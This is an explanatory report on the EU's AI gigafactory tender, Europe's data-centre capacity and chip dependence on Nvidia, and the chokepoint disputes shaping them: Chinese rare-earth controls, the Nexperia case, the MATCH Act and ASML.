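The EU's main public AI computing programme so far is a network of 19 AI factories in 16 countries, a €2.6 billion investment according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU and 38 participating states buy supercomputers through EuroHPC JU. An AI factory combines one of these machines with staff who help researchers and companies use it, and start-ups and small firms get this support free. EuroHPC and the host countries share the cost. EuroHPC owns all or part of the machine, and a national computing centre usually runs it.

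EuroHPC chose the AI factory sites in three rounds. The first seven included Barcelona and Bologna, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. ActuIA reports that France, Germany, Austria, Bulgaria, Poland and Slovenia won the next six, and six more followed in October 2025. In July 2026 EuroHPC was still overseeing construction of the factories, although it had already deployed 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The JUPITER supercomputer in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

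### The gigafactory tender

AI gigafactories are meant to be three to four times as large as the biggest AI factories. EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026, in two sizes:

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for opening phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
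| EU money for expansion, per site | €400 million | €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

EuroHPC's preliminary slides from June give chip numbers in H100 equivalents, so one newer chip counts as several. The seven sites would have a total of 600,000 H100 equivalents at their minimum sizes. That is about ten days of Nvidia's production in 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its output.

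National governments must at least match the EU's money, which brings planned public spending to €10 billion. Private investors are supposed to add €20 billion. Of the EU's €5 billion, only the €1 billion for the opening phase is secured, because the other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

Private consortia would finance and build the sites, which would not be publicly owned. The EU and national governments would buy computing time once the sites were running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the tender caps the EU's purchases at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If national governments matched this, public money would cover about a third of that cost. Public bodies could use their share of the computing time or pass it on to researchers and companies, and the consortium would sell the rest.

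Each consortium needs a coordinator under EU control, but its other members can come from any OECD country, including the United States. EuroHPC JU also lists Pax Silica as a route to eligibility for other countries, so Kazakhstan would seem to qualify, even though it also belongs to China's WAICO. Customers must come from the same group of countries, and EuroHPC must approve high-risk exceptions.

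As of early December 2026, EuroHPC had not chosen any site and had postponed the original bidding deadline of 12 November for both sizes of site. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributes the first delay to a lack of bids. This is weak evidence of low interest, since the deadline was still three weeks away and large consortia often bid at the last moment. An earlier, informal call drew 76 responses. For the medium sites, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives another reason, that governments needed more time to approve their contributions.

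Spain is bidding for a large AI gigafactory through a consortium that includes Banco Santander, Telefónica and the Catalan government, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). EuroHPC expects to choose the winning bids in early 2027 and wants the sites to open within 18 months.

### The capacity gap and the proposed Act

The gigafactories would meet only a small part of the demand the Commission expects. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for the Cloud and AI Development Act puts the EU's data-centre capacity at 12.4 gigawatts in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand. These figures cover all commercial data centres, not just those for AI. The EU has 20% of world capacity and the United States has 42%, although their economies are similar in size.

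Without new measures, the Commission expects capacity to reach about 42 gigawatts in 2036 and the shortfall between capacity and demand to widen to 19 gigawatts, or 12 to 23 in its other scenarios. The 2036 shortfall is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, because the model projects similar growth rates over a long period, 12% a year for supply and 13% for demand. There is stronger evidence of a shortage today, as asking prices for small leases in shared European data centres have risen by 51% since 2022.

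The Commission wants to triple capacity by 2030 according to its impact assessment, but within five to seven years according to its proposal. Tripling capacity in five years would require growth of about 25% a year, twice the forecast rate, and even doing so in seven would require 17% a year.

Under the text now before the European Parliament, every member state where companies are building data centres would have six months to designate at least one "acceleration zone". Authorities would assess the zone in advance and issue a general permit for it. A data centre there would need further permits only for matters specific to it, and officials would have 12 months to decide on them. Member states would also have to stop companies from reserving land or power in the zone just to keep competitors out.

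However, getting a grid connection is often a bigger obstacle than getting a permit. The European Commission finds that a connection takes three to five years in newer markets such as Spain and Italy, and seven to ten in hubs such as Frankfurt and Dublin. Governments would have to consider grid capacity when choosing the zones, but granting a permit does not add capacity to the grid.

The Commission could also give "strategic" status to projects that meet two of five criteria, one of which is using chips designed or made in the EU. Another provision would support advanced AI projects involving at least three member states. The states would pool computing time, and the EU would match it from its own share of EuroHPC's machines if enough was available.

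None of this reserves the new capacity for European companies. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for European data centres by 2028. Faster permits could therefore bring more AI compute to Europe without increasing European control over it. The Commission separately aims for European providers to double their share of the cloud market to 30% by 2035.

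### A site with 100,000 chips

The cost of a gigafactory depends heavily on what counts as a chip. The figures below assume that a site uses Nvidia's B300, which has 3.4 times the performance of an H100 and costs $40,000, or about €35,000. They also include €15,000 per chip for servers, networking and storage, and €10 million per megawatt for the building, power supply and cooling. Each chip uses 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. These are round assumptions, not prices from the tender.

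| | 100,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chips | 29,300 | 100,000 |
| Power | 64 megawatts | 220 megawatts |
| Chips | €1.0 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Other computing equipment | €0.4 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Building, power and cooling | €0.6 billion | €2.2 billion |
| Total | €2.1 billion | €7.2 billion |

The Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per gigafactory lies between the two totals. Its funding rules suggest the larger site, because a consortium would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment, enough for about 118,000 B300s, to receive the full €1 billion of EU money under the 17% cap.

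If American companies supplied all the chips and half of the other computing equipment, they would receive €4.25 billion of the larger total, or 59%. Their share would rise over time, because a building can outlast several generations of chips. If the owner bought three equally expensive generations, it would reach 74%. Nvidia would pass some of this money on to TSMC and Korean memory makers, but little would reach Europe.

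Oracle is developing a larger site for OpenAI, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with plans for about 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and 1.2 gigawatts of power. The chips are an earlier version than the B300, but together they would provide about a million H100 equivalents, ten times the minimum for a large gigafactory and about three times as much as 100,000 B300s.

Electricity also costs more in Europe. At the Commission's average industrial prices of €0.19 per kilowatt-hour in the EU and €0.09 in the United States, the electricity to run 100,000 B300s constantly would cost €366 million a year in the EU and €173 million in the United States. The real difference is probably smaller, because the EU price is for medium-sized users and the site would use about a thousand times as much electricity as they do. In Finland, where the price is €0.101, the bill would be €195 million.

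### If chips, software or priority fail

If suppliers refused to sell new chips, existing data centres would lose computing capacity slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would have failed in a year, and a site without replacements would still have about three-quarters of its chips after three years. The actual loss would be smaller, since many chips work again after a restart or repair.

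A cutoff would limit expansion sooner. A large gigafactory cut off after its opening phase would have 40,000 H100 equivalents instead of 100,000, and it would fall further behind foreign competitors that kept buying newer chips.

Washington has little commercial reason to refuse to sell Europe chips. In its August 2025 trade statement with the US, the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and agreed to adopt security standards against leaks to "destinations of concern" (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). At $40,000 each, that would buy a million chips, far more than the gigafactories need. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the chips would "help the U.S. to maintain their technology edge" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

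But the same deal gives Washington some say over how the sites operate. Under the preliminary terms, a gigafactory must be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", yet its operator must comply with any American restrictions on the use of American chips. A site full of Nvidia chips could hardly meet both conditions if Washington restricted their use by a customer the EU wanted to serve.

If Nvidia stopped supporting its software, the chips would keep working at first. Most AI programs use them through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and an installed copy can normally keep running, though some of the company's business software needs a current licence. Security flaws would become the most urgent problem, especially at sites shared by many customers. European engineers could repair open-source programs, but not the chips' built-in software (firmware), which only Nvidia can sign. New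 AI models would also gradually become harder to run on old versions of CUDA.

A shortage in which Nvidia served its largest customers first is more likely than either kind of cut-off, because it requires no government order. A supplier short of memory or packaging has good commercial reasons to favour the customers who will place the next large order. The impact assessment cites a projection that the hyperscalers would invest $335 billion in 2025, while the French provider OVHcloud invested €361 million in its financial year.

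The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to give the consortia easy access to hardware, according to Eunews (2026). Such letters do not normally guarantee a delivery date. The consortia would bear much of the risk of delays, because the public pays only for computing time they deliver. They must also quote prices for the whole contract, though prices for the expansion phase could be indexed.

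In a December commentary, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) recommends buying from several chip suppliers and using open-source software that can combine their products. This would help if Nvidia delayed an order or raised its prices, but it would do little against an American export ban, because AMD and Qualcomm are American too.

### European AI chips

European companies design AI chips, but most of those on the market are for cameras, robots and small servers. The table compares the peak performance that two companies have announced with that of Nvidia's chips:

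| Chip | Designer | Intended use | Performance (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis | Axelera AI, Netherlands | Cameras and small servers | 0.11 |
| Europa | Axelera AI, Netherlands | Small servers | 0.32 |
| Jotunn8 | VSORA, France | Running models in data centres | 1.6 |
| B300 | Nvidia, United States | Training and running models | 3.4 |

Axelera's chips use little power, which makes them attractive outside data centres, but they could not replace Nvidia's for training large models. Jotunn8 comes closest in peak arithmetic speed, but that does not measure how well thousands of chips work together, and developers have far less software for Jotunn8 than for Nvidia's chips. SiPearl, another French company, designs Rhea1 for European supercomputers, but Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor that would work alongside AI chips.

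A data centre using European-designed chips would still depend on foreign suppliers. TSMC manufactures Jotunn8, which also needs foreign memory. The chip could fall under the US foreign direct product rule, as would chips from the proposed European foundry. European designs would therefore protect Europe better against Nvidia's commercial decisions than against US legal powers.

The gigafactories could give these designers customers, but the preliminary terms only encourage consortia to consider European hardware where it is competitive. Consortia that must compete on price have little reason to choose an unproven chip. If EuroHPC reserved 5% of the minimum capacity for European designs, that would be 30,000 H100 equivalents, or about 18,500 Jotunn8s. An order of that size would be large for a start-up but would pose little risk to the programme.

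### A first step or deeper dependence

Supporters see the gigafactories as a way to guarantee European users access to compute, not to match the hyperscalers. The Good Lobby describes the aim as access to large-scale compute "on European terms, under European rules". In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, the European AI Forum calls the sites critical infrastructure but wants EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it selects them.

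According to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, 18 members of the European Parliament asked how the plan would reduce dependence if a single company supplied the chips. *The AI Gigafactory*, in Policy Review, warns that even pooling European demand could mean subsidising the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

This objection is strongest if the money would otherwise be spent on European chips or software. But a start-up that cannot use a European site will probably rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud provider, and so depend on American companies for both the chips and the service. A gigafactory removes its dependence on the American cloud provider, but not on American chips.

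The benefit shrinks if hyperscalers rent most of the site. Open Future points out that the tender lets them be anchor customers, large early buyers whose contracts help finance construction. They could run their own services on that capacity without following all the site's sovereignty rules. The tender requires a plan to attract more European customers later, but a consortium with a reliable American tenant may put little effort into finding them.

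European demand may therefore matter more than the number of chips. The think tank interface argues that the Commission blames Europe's weakness in AI mainly on a lack of compute and neglects who will use the new sites. The shortage of data-centre space suggests that demand exists, but much of it comes from the hyperscalers. Public bodies would guarantee at most about a third of a gigafactory's computing costs. European companies would have to cover most of the rest by renting capacity, or the site would depend on American customers as well as American chips.

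## Retaliation by China and the leverage of US partners

Europe's data centres depend on American chips, but the companies that make those chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and Chinese minerals. China has used its minerals to pressure the United States, whereas US partners have so far mostly limited themselves to protests.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary commerce gives some governments this kind of power. Companies tend to join the best-connected supplier or service because others already use it, so networks form around a few hubs that are hard to avoid. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The US CLOUD Act uses the panopticon effect, and the suspension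 of Fable 5 in June 2026 was an example of the chokepoint effect.

To use a network's hub as leverage over other states, a government needs jurisdiction over the hub and laws that let it give the hub orders. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian company. When the United States and its allies agree, they can collect information from SWIFT and exclude banks from it. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could gather information from the internet without its allies' consent, but had no institutions for cutting other states off. In chipmaking, the foreign direct product rule gives the United States a legal means of doing so.

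Farrell and Newman name the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China as able to use hubs this way. China's strongest hub is rare earth refining. Rare earths are 17 metals needed for powerful magnets and other products. Several countries mine the ore, but China refines over 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China earns little from these exports compared with the value of the foreign factories that need them, so cutting them off hurts the buyers far more than China.

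### China's mineral controls

China began by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in radio and power chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses. The requirement took effect in August 2023, after Japan's controls on chipmaking tools and before the Dutch ones. In December 2024, the day after the United States announced new rules on these tools, China banned most sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers.

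In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that help magnets withstand heat. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) reports that buyers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling within weeks, and that a few factories talked about cutting shifts. Licensing also has a panopticon effect, because applicants have to tell Chinese officials who will use the material and for what.

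In October 2025 China added five rare earths to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad. A magnet made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For a €1,000 magnet, that threshold is €1, whereas the ordinary US limit of 25% would allow €250 of American content. The rules also covered magnets made abroad with Chinese technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. They included a 50% ownership test, like the one in the Affiliates Rule that BIS had issued ten days earlier. Sales for making processors at 14 nanometres or below would have needed case-by-case approval.

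The rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them in November as part of its truce with the United States. It has since extended the suspension by two months:

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
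| Ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and rules on foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) gives the January date for the ban on metals, and *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) notes that the ban on exports to military users remains. The Next Web says the April 2025 licence requirements are partly suspended, but Global Rift reports that exporters still need a licence for each case. Perhaps Beijing has only been granting licences more freely since the truce.

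CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence* credits the mineral controls and China's refusal to buy American goods with leading the Trump administration to reduce tariffs and narrow some proposed export restrictions. The clearest example is the Affiliates Rule, which Washington suspended in the same truce. China's leverage was not enough to undo the older controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, which stayed in place. Washington did allow H200 sales a month later, but Beijing held up the imports, so access to those chips was probably not its main demand.

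If China cut off rare-earth exports again, it would affect AI compute mostly by delaying new equipment, such as lithography machines, which use rare-earth magnets to move their stages. Chips already in data centres would keep running.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. Each car needs hundreds of them. Nexperia produces most of its wafers in Europe, but before the dispute it sent most of them to Dongguan in southern China for packaging. Wingtech, a Chinese group on the US Entity List, owns Nexperia. On 29 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

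The next day the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions. The government said mismanagement put European technology and production at risk, and denied acting for Washington. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to go for the company to avoid the restrictions. The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, suspended the chief executive in early October.

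On 4 October China banned exports of Nexperia's chips from Chinese plants. The chips cost a few cents each, but carmakers must test a replacement before using it, and many had only a few weeks of stock. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order.

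But the minister could not suspend the court's measures, and the company remained split. Its Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in October 2025. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept its restrictions on Wingtech. Wingtech then reported a loss of 406 million yuan for the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

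Each company has since sued the other in its home country. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and other defendants (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026), and a court in Dongguan has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and an affiliate (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion, alleging that Wingtech and others built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

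The Dutch intervention revealed a chokepoint in the supply of some of the simplest chips on the market and exposed companies with no part in the dispute to Chinese retaliation. A government that matches American controls on chipmaking tools would run a similar risk, even if it had opposed those controls.

### China's response to the MATCH Act

After a House committee approved the MATCH Act in April 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would "decisively take necessary measures" if the bill became law. When a reporter asked about the act's inclusion in the defence bill on 9 December, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China firmly opposed it and would protect its interests, according to Sputnik's *中國外交部：堅決反對美國防授權法案夾帶涉華消極內容* (2026). Neither ministry named a countermeasure.

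In April, China's government issued regulations that allow countermeasures against "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction", according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Under other Chinese decrees adopted in 2026, a foreign company that drops a contract to obey another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, IO+ reports. ASML could therefore face penalties in China if it stopped servicing a Chinese customer's machines, or in the United States if it continued. The EU's Blocking Statute could create a similar conflict, but China could also act against ASML's local staff, offices and unpaid bills.

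China has recently acted more mildly than it has spoken. In August it responded to American telecoms and customs measures by investigating imported printers and copiers, tightening controls on drone exports to the United States and acting against seven American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). It kept its suspensions of mineral export restrictions in place. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November China threatened countermeasures over a new American rule on remote access to AI chips. A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium exports.

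The MATCH Act would hurt China more than those measures did, so China's response could be harsher. If Trump signs the defence bill in December, Beijing could retaliate in January simply by letting its suspensions expire. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might hold back because the act would come from Congress rather than Trump, but acknowledges that Beijing may restrict rare earths anyway.

### What the Dutch could do with ASML

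IO+ relays a common criticism that the Dutch government has given in to pressure from Washington even though ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage. The government could use that leverage by delaying licences for EUV machines, parts or software going to American customers such as Intel and Micron. But EU law allows such licence controls only on grounds such as public security or human rights, so a refusal meant to win a trade dispute would be easy to challenge in court.

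ASML would lose sales before its American customers suffered, because a new machine takes more than a year to affect chip supply. Withholding servicing would work faster but would damage ASML's reputation with every customer. To reduce American AI compute substantially, the Dutch would also have to cut off TSMC, but Taiwan has no part in the dispute and Europe's data centres need TSMC's chips.

Washington could respond to a Dutch cut-off by withholding the light sources that ASML builds in California, which would stop ASML from making EUV machines for anyone. Each government can stop production, so a full cut-off is hardly a credible threat from either. The Dutch could more plausibly slow some licences or make future cooperation on controls conditional on keeping their own authority.

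### The EU Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU regulation in force since December 2023, is a better legal fit. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act seems to meet this definition, since it would impose American controls on Dutch exports unless the Dutch government adopted matching ones.

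The European Commission has up to four months to examine a case. Member states then normally have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. The decision requires a majority of at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population, so no single country can veto it. The EU must try to negotiate before it adopts countermeasures, which can include tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment or intellectual property rights.

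If the Commission started on the day the MATCH Act became law, member states would need about six months to establish coercion. The Act as announced gave allies 150 days to match American controls, so under that deadline the American measures would come first. The later House text allows 240 days, which would leave about two months for the negotiations the EU must try before it retaliates. The Commission could start earlier, since the instrument also covers threats.

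The harm to Europe would depend on the target. Restricting American cloud services would immediately hurt European customers, most of whom rely on them. Excluding American bidders from new public contracts would do less harm, because existing services could continue. If Washington retaliated with tariffs, however, German carmakers and Irish drug factories would suffer for a measure that mainly helped a Dutch company. Emmanuel Macron said in December that Europe "must show solidarity" with a member state under economic pressure (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*). France also called for using the instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat before the EU acted.

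### Refusing to enforce American rules

Partner governments could also cut back on the inspections and information-sharing that American controls rely on, or object when Washington acts against smuggling in other countries. ChinaTalk reports that Japan and the Netherlands have implicitly accepted such action against smugglers of restricted tools.

Quiet non-cooperation would do a partner government little harm at first, so it is easier than retaliation. The United States would have to investigate more cases itself, with fewer inspectors and less access. But companies would still risk American penalties, because a Dutch official's inaction does not protect ASML from BIS. Partners would also lose some security, since the Dutch government agrees that certain machines should not reach military users. Non-cooperation would weaken enforcement against chip smuggling more than it would weaken a ban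 on ASML, which is too large and visible to ignore an American order.

### Whether using a chokepoint weakens it

Critics of export controls often argue that every use of a chokepoint weakens it by encouraging buyers to find substitutes. If that is right, using one pays only when

gain from using it > yearly value of keeping it × years of life lost

Suppose a chokepoint is worth 10 points a year as a deterrent and would last 12 years if unused, but only eight if used. Using it makes sense only if the owner gains more than 40 points, the value of the four lost years. Once buyers have started building substitutes, a second use might shorten the chokepoint's life by only one more year, so the owner would need to gain just over 10 points. A government that has already used its chokepoint therefore has less reason to hold back.

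There is good evidence that buyers who depend on a dominant supplier look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Germany developed wireless because Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables, as Farrell and Newman recount. After China restricted rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas and cut China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025, three months after China's new licensing rule, the US Defense Department guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. Nexperia's two halves are each looking for ways to operate without the other.

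Efforts to replace a chokepoint can take a long time and still fail. China still refines over 90% of rare earths, 16 years after its dispute with Japan. When prices fell after 2011, investors lost interest in competing mines, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. A government can therefore protect a chokepoint by restoring supply before competitors become profitable. This may be one effect of China's current suspensions of export controls. SWIFT also remains central to international payments even though Iranian and Russian banks have been excluded, because a replacement is of little use until many banks join it. The Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and China still has no production EUV machine of its own.

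The claim describes the incentives correctly but overstates the results. How fast a chokepoint erodes depends mostly on what stops others from copying it. For rare earths, the main obstacles are price, pollution and the time needed to build plants, and governments can overcome these with guaranteed purchases. For EUV machines, the obstacle is technical knowledge spread across hundreds of suppliers, which takes much longer to acquire even with funding. Dutch leverage is therefore likely to outlast China's, although China can use its leverage with far less damage to itself than the Netherlands can.
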